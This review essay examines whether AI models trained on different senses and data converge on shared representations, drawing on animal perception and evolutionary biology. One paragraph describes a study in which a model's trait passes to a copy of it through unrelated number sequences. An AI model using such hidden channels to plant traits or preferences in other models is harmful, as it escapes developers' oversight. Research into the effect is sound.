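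Comparing the two objects in each pair is a more detailed test because it removes the influence of shape. On these differences, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not detectably with sighted people (0.23). One might expect this if both GPT-4 and blind people depend on language for information about colour. But there were only 30 pairs, and blind and sighted people also agreed with each other (0.51), so the contrast needs repeating.

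Large language models can now name the colours of particular things more accurately than many blind people can. Hauptman and colleagues cite research in which only half the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while every sighted participant did. GPT-4 can even state that axolotls are pink. Some smaller models do worse because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual, so text may overrepresent green bananas. The text evidently contains the facts, but learning them from it may take far more reading and a better memory than any person has.

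### Category regions in the brain without sight

If some brain regions respond to particular categories even in people who have never seen, the brain doesn't need visual experience to separate those categories. Kim and colleagues report that, in several brain-imaging studies, the ventral occipitotemporal cortex represented objects similarly in blind and sighted people. This area includes much of the human region in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared responses to 92 photographs.

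Researchers disagree about whether these are representations of what objects look like. Kim and colleagues point out that the imaging work focused on broad categories, such as faces and places. Blind and sighted people could share those categories but still represent individual animals differently, as they did in the sorting task. Researchers also can't tell from similar brain activity whether the categories came from language, from touch and hearing, or from inherited wiring.

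Other imaging work suggests that sight adds a second representation to the one that comes from language. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes evidence, reviewed by Bi, that the brains of both blind and sighted people hold colour knowledge derived from language, and that only those of sighted people also hold a sensory form. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to an abstract word such as "freedom" or to "rain", which they can feel and hear. A concept learned through language may therefore serve many of the same purposes as one learned through sight but be represented differently.

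### What models recover from text, and what pictures add

Abdou and colleagues reviewed studies from 2015 to 2020, which found that text models captured an object's category or use better than its perceptual features. More recent models recover some of those features too. Ramidi and Scharp describe how Du and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects and came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a model that also handles images. The researchers summarized the judgments from each source with 66 dimensions, and both models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones. The models' dimensions included broad categories, such as "animal-related", and visual features, such as fine-grained pattern.

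These judgments show what a model can use to answer a question, whereas the colour experiments measured how its internal states are arranged. That difference may explain why GPT-4 can give the colour of an axolotl even though language models' internal colour spaces match human perception only loosely. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* also reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well colours go with concepts correlate strongly with people's ratings.

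It is less clear what training on images adds. Huh and colleagues expect that its main benefit could be letting a model reach the same representation with less data. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between early models that combined vision with language and those that learned from text alone. Loyola and colleagues included one newer model that combined the two, but left open whether images strengthen the match with human colour perception in a model's later layers.

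There is also some evidence that adding words to pictures helps. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes how Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human judgments of colour similarity. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, came closest to the fine structure of those judgments. The captions may have taught it something about how people group colours, although CLIP also differs from other networks in its training data and objective.

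### What a match between pictures and text can show

Colour can be used to distinguish the structure of the world from the structure of human perception. By wavelength, violet light is much closer to aqua than to orange. But in BERT, as in the perceptual colour space CIELAB, violet's nearest neighbours include orange, and aqua is among the colours farthest from it. BERT's arrangement comes from the writing of people whose eyes and brains arrange the colours of the spectrum in a circle, since the order of wavelengths could not have produced it.

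Human vision also shapes what a vision model learns from photographs. Ordinary cameras record three bands of light chosen to suit human eyes, and people decide what to photograph. When a vision model and a language model represent colour in similar ways, the similarity may therefore come from human vision.

The agreement still shows that some of the structure in what people see is preserved in language, and that a model without visual input can recover it. For broad groups of animals, which differ in their bodies and habitats as well as their looks, that structure may well exist independently of human perception. But pictures and text would match in much the same way if the structure came only from how the people who took the pictures and wrote the text perceive animals. Telling these explanations apart requires a model whose input did not pass through human perception, or one whose sensors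 detect differences that people miss.

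## Models trained on sound, touch and scientific instruments

Telescopes, microphones and touch sensors record physical signals directly, rather than through a writer's description. Models trained on these signals therefore resemble the bat and the bee more closely than vision and language models do. But agreement between two such models can mean different things, depending on how researchers trained them.

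| Training design | What happens | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Each model learns from one sensor, and researchers compare the models afterwards | The models became alike without any push to agree |
| Paired training | The models learn from matched readings of the same events | The sensors have some information in common |
| One model, several sensors | A single network processes signals from different sensors | The network arranges the signals alike, perhaps because of its own structure |

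Only separate training tests whether models converge spontaneously.

### Touch sensors trained to agree

Some robot touch sensors film a soft pad as it deforms, others measure changes in a magnetic field, and others measure electrical resistance under pressure. A program that learned to control a robot with one sensor usually doesn't work with another, so engineers have tried to create a common representation for data from different sensors.

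In *TACTX*, Park, Bhadang and colleagues (2026) mounted a different sensor on each finger of a gripper, so that every grasp of a symmetrical object gave two readings of the same contact. Each sensor had its own network, which turned each reading into 16 numbers. Training pulled the numbers for matching contacts together and pushed the others apart. It also required each set of numbers to be enough to reconstruct both sensors' readings.

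The researchers then checked whether a simple classifier could tell from the 16 numbers which of the three sensors had produced them. After training that rewarded agreement, the classifier was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. After training that required only the reconstructions, it was right 67.5% of the time. Another classifier, which learned to name ten objects from one sensor, was right 60.8% of the time with new contacts from that sensor and 56.2% with the other sensors. The shared representation was therefore useful across sensors, but it still contained some information about which sensor had produced each reading.

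In *UniTac-NV* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the representations of two touch sensors also became aligned, although nothing in the training score measured alignment. The rest of the training setup explains this, rather than spontaneous convergence. A robot arm pressed each sensor against the same objects at the same angles and with the same forces, giving 2,275 matched contacts per object. Each sensor had its own encoder, but both encoders fed a single decoder that had to reproduce the readings of both sensors. For each contact, the decoder therefore had to produce the same 99 numbers whichever encoder supplied its input, and this is easiest when both encoders supply nearly the same input.

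The decoder did relatively poorly at converting readings from the sensor with nine sensing units into readings for the one with 24 when the object was irregular and not in the training data. The nine-unit sensor probably did not capture some of the missing detail.

Other projects also pair sensor data with human language. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AnyTouch*, aligned four touch sensors partly by matching their readings to written descriptions, many of which came from GPT-4o. Any agreement between those sensors could therefore come partly from the descriptions.

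### Sound and vibration from the same surface

Two sensors can also be compared by the predictions made from their data. In *Beyond Multimodal Alignment*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used microphone recordings of the sound and accelerometer recordings of the vibration as a machine scanned 118 surfaces at different speeds, directions and forces. They asked whether either recording could be used to predict how the same surface would vibrate in further scans.

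They tested this on 19 surfaces that they had kept out of training. For all 19, predictions from sound and from vibration were closer when they were for the same surface. The average squared distance between them was 4.5 times larger for two different surfaces.

Tan and colleagues fitted the two sensors separately, used different scans for each, and did not train them to agree. However, they translated both sensors' readings into the terms of one fixed model, built from the vibrations of the training surfaces. A shared target can make systems agree even if they exchange no data, as the shared colour names may have done for Laakso and Cottrell's networks.

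The predictions were also not very accurate. Their error was about 0.69 for vibration and 0.83 to 0.86 for sound, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average surface. Predictions from two sensors can thus agree fairly well about a surface while both fail to capture much of how it behaves.

### Galaxies in pictures and spectra

Astronomy provides a real case of models trained separately. A telescope camera images a galaxy in a few broad bands of light. A spectrograph spreads the light out and measures its brightness in many narrow bands, producing a list of numbers instead of a picture.

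*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 image models with Specformer, a model trained only on spectra. The image models processed pictures from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a ground-based telescope, and Specformer processed spectra of the same galaxies. The researchers also tested each image model with different sensors by giving it pictures of the same galaxies from two telescopes. The table gives the range of scores across the 31 models, corrected for chance.

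| Compared with the Hyper Suprime-Cam pictures | Galaxies | Agreement on ten nearest neighbours | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectra, processed by Specformer | 18,600 | 0.5% to 1.4% | 16% to 46% |
| Pictures from another ground-based survey, same model | 102,000 | 0.6% to 3.8% | 32% to 95% |
| Infrared pictures from the James Webb Space Telescope, same model | 1,670 | 7% to 16% | 15% to 62% |

The neighbour scores can't be compared across rows because the collections differ so much in size. For the spectra, random neighbours would agree about 0.05% of the time. The real agreement was at least ten times higher, but even the best image model shared only about one neighbour with Specformer for every seven galaxies.

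Most of the image models had learned from everyday photographs, and some from captions too, but AstroPTv2 had learned only from images of galaxies. Its largest version had the highest neighbour agreement with Specformer, and its three versions had the three highest CKA scores. Models can therefore develop somewhat similar representations without learning from human language or everyday photographs.

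The more a simple formula could recover about each galaxy from an image model, such as the galaxy's mass and distance, the more neighbours that model also tended to share with Specformer. A galaxy's brightness in one colour band is roughly a sum over part of its spectrum, much like the response of a receptor in an eye, so two models that both arranged galaxies by colour would share some neighbours without representing anything deeper. Borrell and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the agreement must come from the physics of the galaxies because pictures and spectra have essentially no low-level statistics in common. The analysis also left out DINOv3, a family of image models whose larger versions mostly agreed less with Specformer than the smallest did.

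### Shared neighbours without a shared code

In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a formula that works on one set of representations also works on another set with similar neighbours. They used 36 models and galaxies observed by several instruments. Neighbour agreement was above chance in all 139 comparisons between a model's representations of different observations, including some between pictures and spectra.

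The researchers then fitted a linear formula that estimated a galaxy's *redshift*, the stretching of its light, from a model's representation of a picture of the galaxy. On new galaxies from the same telescope, the formula explained about half the variation in redshift on average. On the same model's representations of pictures from another telescope, it in every case did worse than guessing the average redshift. The median score there was −1.43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

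This test is demanding because it requires the representations themselves to match, not just their order of similarity. If infrared pictures shifted all of a model's representations equally in one direction, every neighbour would stay the same, but the formula's estimates could all be badly wrong. Duraphe and colleagues accept that a small adapter between the two sets of representations might improve the results, so the two sets might still differ only by a simple transformation.

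It is also unclear what the shared neighbours had in common. In the comparison between ground-based and Webb pictures, 97% of the neighbour agreement remained after the researchers removed everything that a linear formula could attribute to brightness, colour and redshift. Both telescopes had photographed the same patches of sky, so the angle of a galaxy or another object in the frame might explain some of the remaining agreement. That would not explain agreement involving spectra, which contain no picture.

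The two astronomy studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Borrell and colleagues found that neighbour agreement rose with size in 62% of 96 comparisons. Duraphe and colleagues found no such increase after allowing for the width and family of the models.

### Molecules and materials

Chemists can describe a molecule to a computer as a string of characters or as a list of atoms and their positions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, some trained on strings, some on atomic positions and some on proteins, including a few ordinary language models.

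For small molecules, the representations of models that use text strings and models that use atomic positions were less similar than those of models that share a format. They were still more similar than those of vision and language models in the original tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For proteins, the similarity between models that use the sequence and models that use the shape was almost twice that of the most similar string and position models for small molecules.

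These formats are much less independent than a bat's ears and a bee's eyes. A string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and the small molecules in the test were all close to their most stable shapes. As Edamadaka and colleagues point out, the string therefore contained most of the relevant information about the atoms' positions. Neither format is a sensor reading. The experiment is close to the ideal case in the derivation by Huh and colleagues, where each input identifies the same underlying event, so their theory would predict some agreement.

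Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to the best model's. An exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. Its weaker results on a more varied test fit this explanation.

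On familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset resembled each other most, even if their architectures differed. The researchers then tested models trained mainly on materials on a set of large, complex molecules unlike their training data. Nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information, and models with similar architectures now resembled each other most. Overall measures of similarity were higher than on the familiar materials, while neighbour agreement was lower. The representations were alike because they lacked the same information, so a high similarity score is not evidence that models have learned the structure of the world.

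Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, found that seven models that predict how atoms interact arrange atoms' surroundings in a consistent way. They described each atom's surroundings by their relation to a common set of reference examples, so they didn't need to match the models' axes. But all seven models take the same kind of input and learned from overlapping sets of chemicals, so this is better evidence of agreement across architectures than across senses.

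### An odour model tested on other species

Smell offers a direct connection between AI models and animals. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* describes a neural network that takes a molecule's structure as input and was trained on data about how people perceive odours. The researchers used its internal representation to predict the responses of receptors, nerve cells and whole animals in many other datasets.

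They also found that molecules that occur together in nature tend to be close together in the network's odour space, and that chains of metabolic reactions follow smooth paths through it. They suggest that many land animals have evolved to detect the same chemical signals, so their Umwelten for smell may be more alike than scientists had thought. Ants and rats fit this idea, because their neural odour spaces partly match even though their receptors are unrelated. The idea also fits the theory of Huh and colleagues, in which learners place things that often occur together close to each other.

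Successful prediction doesn't show that the odour spaces match, because researchers usually fit a new formula for each set of responses. The network was also given the structure of each molecule, so its success in other species may come more from general chemistry than from anything it learned about human smell.

An experiment on mice suggests that chemistry is at least part of the explanation. *Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* compared features from a network trained on human odour perception with activity in the first smell-processing centre of the mouse brain. It used 59 odours, nearly all from 12 chemical classes. Eight of the ten main patterns that emerged each corresponded to the mouse's sensitivity to a single class, even though people's reports had shaped the features.

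Different odour models also resemble one another. According to *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, one model's odour space can be predicted from another's with a correlation of 0.85. But those models are all tied to human perception, so their agreement is weak evidence about other species. A better test would be to train one model on human reports and another on insect responses, then compare where they place molecules absent from both training sets.

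Even if a person and a mosquito agreed closely about which odours are alike, they might react to some of them in opposite ways. *Machine Learning Based Modelling of Human and Insect Olfaction* describes a search for chemicals that repel insects, and many of the predicted repellents have smells people describe as fruity or floral.

### What a decisive experiment would need

The comparison between AstroPTv2 and Specformer comes closest to a fair test, since the two models trained separately and without captions. But both of their instruments record light, and nobody has checked whether the models agree on broad groups of galaxies, on the order within those groups, or on both. A stronger experiment might use sonar and an ultraviolet camera, which respond to different physical properties. It would need the following features:

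1. **Sensors unlike human ones.** At least one sensor should detect differences that people miss, such as ultraviolet patterns or echoes from a hollow object. Random routes through the environment would keep people from choosing what the sensors record.

2. **No human captions or labels.** Each model could learn by predicting missing or future parts of its own signal. The researchers should define the groups used for testing from physical measurements, such as size and stiffness, because everyday categories would bring human judgment back in.

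3. **Separate training.** The sonar model and the camera model should learn in different places, with no matched readings and no common target. The researchers would need matched readings only for the final test, in places new to both models. Using several architectures would help to show whether any agreement came from the design of the networks.

4. **Tests of coarse and fine structure.** Comparing averages for each group, or the closest 1% of items, would measure broad agreement. Comparing distances within each group, or the ten closest items in a very large collection, would measure agreement in detail.

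The scores would also need reference points. Shuffling the matches between items would give the level expected by chance. Comparing two models trained separately on data from the same kind of sensor would give a realistic maximum. Scoring the raw signals and untrained networks would show how much agreement existed before learning.

If the trained models agreed no more than the raw signals did, learning would have added nothing to the match. If they agreed only on broad groups, the result would resemble the one for vision and language models, but in that case human descriptions couldn't explain it. The strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also requires agreement within groups to rise as both models improve, at least for the properties that both sensors can detect.

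## Shared ancestry and shared training data

A sonar model and a camera model that learn in different places could still form similar representations because they share a network design, just as bats and dolphins both have the ears of a mammal. If two systems inherited a similarity from one source, finding it in the second system adds little evidence about the world.

### Inherited and convergent similarities

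Biologists call a similarity *homologous* if species inherited it from a common ancestor, and *convergent* if their lineages acquired it separately. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because both animals inherited forelimbs from a four-legged ancestor and their lineages evolved them into wings separately. The shape of the wings is therefore evidence about what flight requires, but the bones they share are not.

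To show that a category is convergent, we need a reason to think that the common ancestor lacked it. Timing sometimes provides one. Flowering plants appeared hundreds of millions of years after the lineages of insects and vertebrates split, so a bat and a bee can't have inherited a category of flowers from their common ancestor. They could have inherited something more general, such as an ability to learn which things yield food. Solid objects are the shared category with the best support among living animals, but they are also one of the hardest to separate from common descent, because any ancestor that moved around had to deal with obstacles.

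### Why related species count as fewer cases

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein illustrated the statistical side of this problem with a researcher who has measured brain size and body size in eight species and wants to know whether the two are related. If all eight lineages split at the same moment and then evolved separately, they are eight independent cases. But if they are four pairs of close relatives, the members of each pair share most of their history, so there are only about four independent cases. An ordinary statistical test would treat them as eight and too often find a relationship that isn't there.

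*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) describes a worst case in which 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Brain size and body size are unrelated within each group, but one group happens to be larger in both. A line fitted to all 40 points therefore slopes upwards, and the result is statistically significant. But a straight line can always join two clusters. The 40 species count as only about three independent points, and adding more species from the same two groups would not help.

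Felsenstein's solution is to analyse differences between related species. The difference in body size between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, which no other species shared. The researcher calculates this difference for each pair, then averages each pair and compares the averages, and so on down the family tree. Dividing each difference by its expected spread, which grows with the time since the split, puts them on one scale. Eight species yield seven independent differences, which the researcher uses to test whether lineages that gained larger bodies also gained larger brains. The method requires a known family tree and a model of how traits change. It is unnecessary if traits adapt to current conditions so fast that ancestry no longer affects them, but Felsenstein doubted that this happens often.

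The evidence on shared categories has the same weakness. For example, six broad kinds of animal can tell larger groups of items from smaller ones, but five of the six are vertebrates, which may all have inherited the ability from one ancestor. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that patterns of brain connectivity, too, reflect the evolutionary relationships between species.

### Old genes in separately evolved organs

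Even organs that evolved separately may share parts inherited from a common ancestor. According to *The new biology*, an influential 1977 study concluded that light-sensing cells had evolved from scratch 40 to 65 times. But in the 1990s, researchers found that distantly related animals use many of the same genes to build their eyes. Mutations in one of these genes, *Pax6*, cause similar eye defects in mice, humans and fruit flies.

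*Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which Halder and colleagues switched on the mouse version of *Pax6* in fly tissue where the gene is normally inactive. The tissue grew extra units of a fly's compound eye. The mouse gene could therefore start eye development, but the fly's other genes determined what kind of eye formed.

Biologists use the term *deep homology* for organs that evolved separately but depend on genes inherited from a common ancestor. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* lists the eyes of vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods (such as octopuses) and cnidarians (such as jellyfish) as examples. The usual explanation is that the common ancestor had a simpler structure, perhaps a type of cell or a network of genes, and each lineage built on it.

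A gene shared by two lineages does not prove that their common ancestor had the organ it helps to build. According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, *Pax6* is older than the eyes of either insects or vertebrates, and each lineage recruited it separately. Another ancient gene, *Distal-less*, helps to form butterfly eyespots, the limbs of four-legged animals and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, which are clearly different organs. A rival view is that the common ancestor already had simple eyes controlled by *Pax6*. *Ciliary photoreceptors in sea urchin larvae indicate pan-deuterostome cell type conservation* leaves the question open, because the light-sensing cells of sea urchin larvae lack *Pax6* and its partner genes, which could be either the original state or a later loss.

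### Which animal comparisons help most

The most informative comparisons are between distant relatives whose common ancestor probably lacked the trait. Insects and vertebrates are a good pair, as are octopuses and vertebrates, whose lineages separately evolved large brains and eyes with a lens. Comparing ants with rats is therefore a better test of shared odour similarity than comparing two rodents.

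Even insects, octopuses and vertebrates share nerve cells, light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and genes such as *Pax6*. They also live with the same sunlight, gravity and chemistry. The comparison is meant to reveal the influence of these shared surroundings, but shared biology confounds it at least slightly for every pair of animals on Earth.

### Bats, dolphins and a cow

Bats and toothed whales evolved echolocation separately, so biologists have looked for signs that their genes converged too. *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals* (Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,326 genes across 22 mammals. Each gene specifies a chain of amino acids. For each position in the chain, the researchers calculated how well the data fitted the accepted family tree and a false tree that grouped the dolphin with the echolocating bats. They counted a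 better fit to the false tree as a sign of convergence.

They reported such signs in nearly 200 genes. On average, genes linked to hearing favoured the false tree more than randomly chosen genes did. The researchers tested their results against simulated evolution and random family trees, but they did not check how much convergence the same method would find between an echolocating bat and an equally distant animal that doesn't echolocate.

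In *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data* (2015), Thomas and Hahn counted the positions in 6,400 genes where two lineages had separately changed to the same amino acid. They compared the count for a microbat and a dolphin with the count for a microbat and a cow. Cows are fairly close relatives of dolphins, so the two animals in each pair have been evolving apart for the same length of time.

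| | Microbat and dolphin | Microbat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent changes | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Sensory genes among them | 22 | 22 |
| Share of the genes with signs of positive selection in both animals | 6.6% | 8.0% |

More than half the genes that had converged between the microbat and the dolphin had also converged between the microbat and the cow. Only 14 genes had converged between the two echolocators and in no other pair, and none had a known sensory role. Thomas and Hahn describe a second reanalysis, which applied the original measure to echolocating bats and the cow. The scores had the same distribution as in the bat–dolphin comparison.

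Convergent changes are common because there are only 20 standard amino acids, and many positions in a protein tolerate just a few of them. The total for the cow, which does not echolocate, shows that a total of 1,372 genes is not strong evidence for a genetic basis of echolocation.

A good baseline therefore matches the systems of interest in everything except the trait in question. Shuffling captions, the usual way to correct alignment scores for chance, tests only whether two models' similarity spaces are related at all, and two models with the same architecture and training data would easily pass. The AI equivalent of the cow is a model with the same inheritance that has not learned about the world.

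### What AI models inherit

AI models have no common ancestor in the biological sense, but they have many common sources:

| What models share | How it can make them agree |
|---|---|
| Web pages | Developers collect text from many of the same sites, along with its errors and associations. |
| Photographs | People choose what to photograph and how to frame it. |
| Human labels | Learning to name the same categories pushes models to separate the same things. |
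| Architectures | Networks of one design process an input in similar ways even before training. |
| Training objectives | Models that all predict the next word gain from many of the same distinctions. |
| Outputs of earlier models | One model's captions or answers can become another's training data. |

Bosch and colleagues argue that today's models all have a human-centred Umwelt. Most studies of convergence in vision use datasets such as ImageNet and COCO, which consist of still colour pictures of human environments, and most of the networks studied are transformers or convolutional networks. Researchers may therefore have mistaken one cluster of similar systems for a universal pattern.

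Among the models of atoms and materials, shared data mattered most on familiar materials and shared architecture on unfamiliar molecules.

### Networks before training

Untrained networks can show how much similarity comes from architecture and input alone. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the models' internal states at the end of each problem, then repeated the comparison after replacing the models' learned weights with random values.

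| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Agreement on nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training. They attribute the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared patterns in the data, rather than to convergence on a common model of reality.

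Random networks can agree because they still process real text. Random transformers all mix the words of a problem in roughly the same way, so problems with similar wording, length or format probably end up close together in each of them. The 800 problems came from four tests with different formats, which would make such grouping easier.

The result has several limits. CKA can be high by chance when there are only 800 items and each representation has a thousand or more values. Chance doesn't explain the neighbour scores, though, because chance agreement on five neighbours would be less than 0.01. The choice of layer also matters. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained figure. All 14 models process text with transformers, so the result may not extend to models with different architectures or sensors. Untrained networks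 scored near zero in the comparison of directions between items, which covered vision and language models.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found a different pattern for neighbours. It compared trained and untrained versions of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, using pairs of related words. CKA was again far higher without training, at about 0.81 compared with 0.01 after training, but neighbour agreement was three to six times higher after training. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few very large values that dominate the trained models' representations. The two studies may disagree about neighbours because single words give an untrained network much less shared wording and format than whole problems do, but this is a guess, since the second study tested only one pair of models.

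Even if representations are more similar before training than after, the similarity after training may not be left over from before. Training could remove agreement based on wording and create a smaller amount based on meaning. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the same items are neighbours before and after training.

### Moving a state from one model to another

Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether one model could use another's internal states. A small network learned to convert one model's states into another's, using questions that both had processed. On 20 new questions, the converted state was closest to the state for the right question 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance. These pairs involved Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, which all process text from left to right. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text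 in both directions at once, did no better than chance.

In a harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted a converted state into the second model while it was writing, and checked whether the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. This worked in 23% of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and never when the inserted state came from the wrong question. It never worked for either pair with Mistral as the receiver, even though the conversion had worked well. When it succeeded, the text was usually on a related topic and did not answer the question. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

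Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the models' similarity depends partly on architecture, because CKA was higher among the three left-to-right models than between any of them and FLAN-T5. But neighbour agreement did not show this difference, and FLAN-T5 was also trained differently from the others.

The study also found that, in most of the models, words for related things, which often appear together in the training text, tended to have similar representations. Synonyms reliably had similar representations only in Mistral. This suggests that the models had learned which words occur together more than which words mean the same. But this result is weak evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues expect models to learn about the world from what occurs together.

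### Shared mistakes and inherited quirks

Models might agree on a correct answer because it is correct, so shared mistakes are better evidence of common origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

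Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a well-designed wrong option looks right to anyone who half understands the subject. Even so, a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first provides little independent confirmation of the first model's answers.

Internal similarity can also be high where models fail. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of a hard problem, which makes their internal states more alike. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

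Models with a common origin can even pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy began naming the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, so the two models came to agree about owls without either learning anything about them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

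### How many independent models are there?

A simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra cases. Suppose that *n* models each estimate the same quantity, such as how similar cats and dogs are, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. If the errors of a single model have variance σ², the error of the average has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

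With independent models, it would be σ²/*n*. The correlated models are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 models, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Adding models soon stops helping. However many there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 when the correlation is 0.8.

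*r* measures how much two models' errors agree, so a similarity score can't simply replace it. Two models may have a CKA of 0.8 because both are accurate. Measuring their errors directly requires knowing the correct similarity space, if there is one, and tests with known answers give only a rough guide to those errors.

Real models also fall into families, so some are more closely correlated than others. Of Usama and Chang's 14 models, four were versions of Qwen 2.5, three were Gemma models and two were LLaMA models. The 14 models form 91 pairs, but far from 91 independent comparisons, for the same reason that Felsenstein's 40 species were not 40 independent cases.

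### When inheritance and convergence occur together

Defenders of convergence can reply that a common origin doesn't rule it out. Bats and dolphins inherited their basic ear structure from an early mammal but evolved echolocation separately. Some of the genes they both inherited may also have evolved similar changes separately. *WGCCRR* notes that laboratory experiments have linked convergent changes in Prestin, a protein that amplifies sound in the inner ear, to functions relevant to echolocation. A genome-wide count of convergent changes can obscure a few important ones among hundreds of coincidences.

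Allard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later looked for such changes by removing shared history from the comparison. In *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis*, they paired each echolocator with a relative that doesn't echolocate, matching a microbat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep. They then trained a statistical model to separate the echolocators from their partners using as few proteins as possible. A feature that both members of a pair had inherited could not help the model separate them.

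Among the 100 proteins that contributed most, those involved in hearing were far more common than expected by chance. As a control, the researchers swapped the labels in one pair, so that the dolphin and the fruit bat counted as the echolocators, and the excess disappeared. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two pairs of species, and Allard and colleagues accept that a link to hearing genes is circumstantial. The convergence may also be less exact than the 2013 study suggested. *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators* found 45 genes with parallel changes in all four types of echolocator it compared, but the positions of the changes differed between comparisons.

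The reply also applies to AI. A language model may get its arrangement of animals from human writers and still be right about the animals. Shared architectures could have a similar explanation, since developers keep the designs that learn well from real data. But the agreement could also come from human habits or the quirks of one design, so the reply shows only that convergence is possible.

### Varying data, architecture and sensor separately

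Researchers could separate these explanations by extending the proposed experiment with sonar and an ultraviolet camera. They would train models in every combination of the two sensors, two environments and two architectures, such as a transformer and a convolutional network. This gives eight kinds of model and 28 pairs:

| The two models differ in | Number of pairs | What the comparison measures |
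|---|---|---|
| One factor | 12 | How much that factor alone reduces agreement |
| Two factors | 12 | Whether the effects of the factors add up |
| All three factors | 4 | How much agreement survives when the models share least |

Repeating each combination from several random starting points would show how much two models differ when all three factors are the same. The training objective could be a fourth factor, which would double the number of combinations. Bosch and colleagues also recommend trying less common architectures and giving models bodies.

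Each model would also need a partner for comparison, like the sheep or the fruit bat. A copy trained on the same recordings, cut into short pieces and shuffled, would be a better partner than an untrained copy. It would receive the same kinds of signal but could not learn which things persist or what follows what. The researchers could then remove the similarities already present in the partners and compare what each model had gained from the intact recordings.

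If the four pairs that differ in every factor still showed similar gains, neither a shared architecture nor shared data could easily explain the similarity. If the similarity disappeared whenever the architecture changed, the original agreement would have come mainly from network design.

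## Whether action shapes categories beyond sensory input

The sonar and camera models in the proposed experiment would learn only from recordings. Animals also climb, dig, chase and eat, and these abilities may influence how they represent the world. To separate the influence of action from that of the senses, we need to ask whether two learners would form different categories if they received the same sensory stream but could do different things.

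It is hard to test whether action shapes categories beyond sensory input, because moving changes what an animal senses. A squirrel that climbs a tree gets a close view of the upper branches, while a rabbit sees them only from below. If the two animals categorized trees differently, the cause could be their different climbing abilities or what each had seen.

### Three effects of action

An animal's actions affect what it senses. For example, it may never learn what is under a stone unless it turns the stone over. This effect works entirely through the senses, so a second animal that received the same input could learn the same things.

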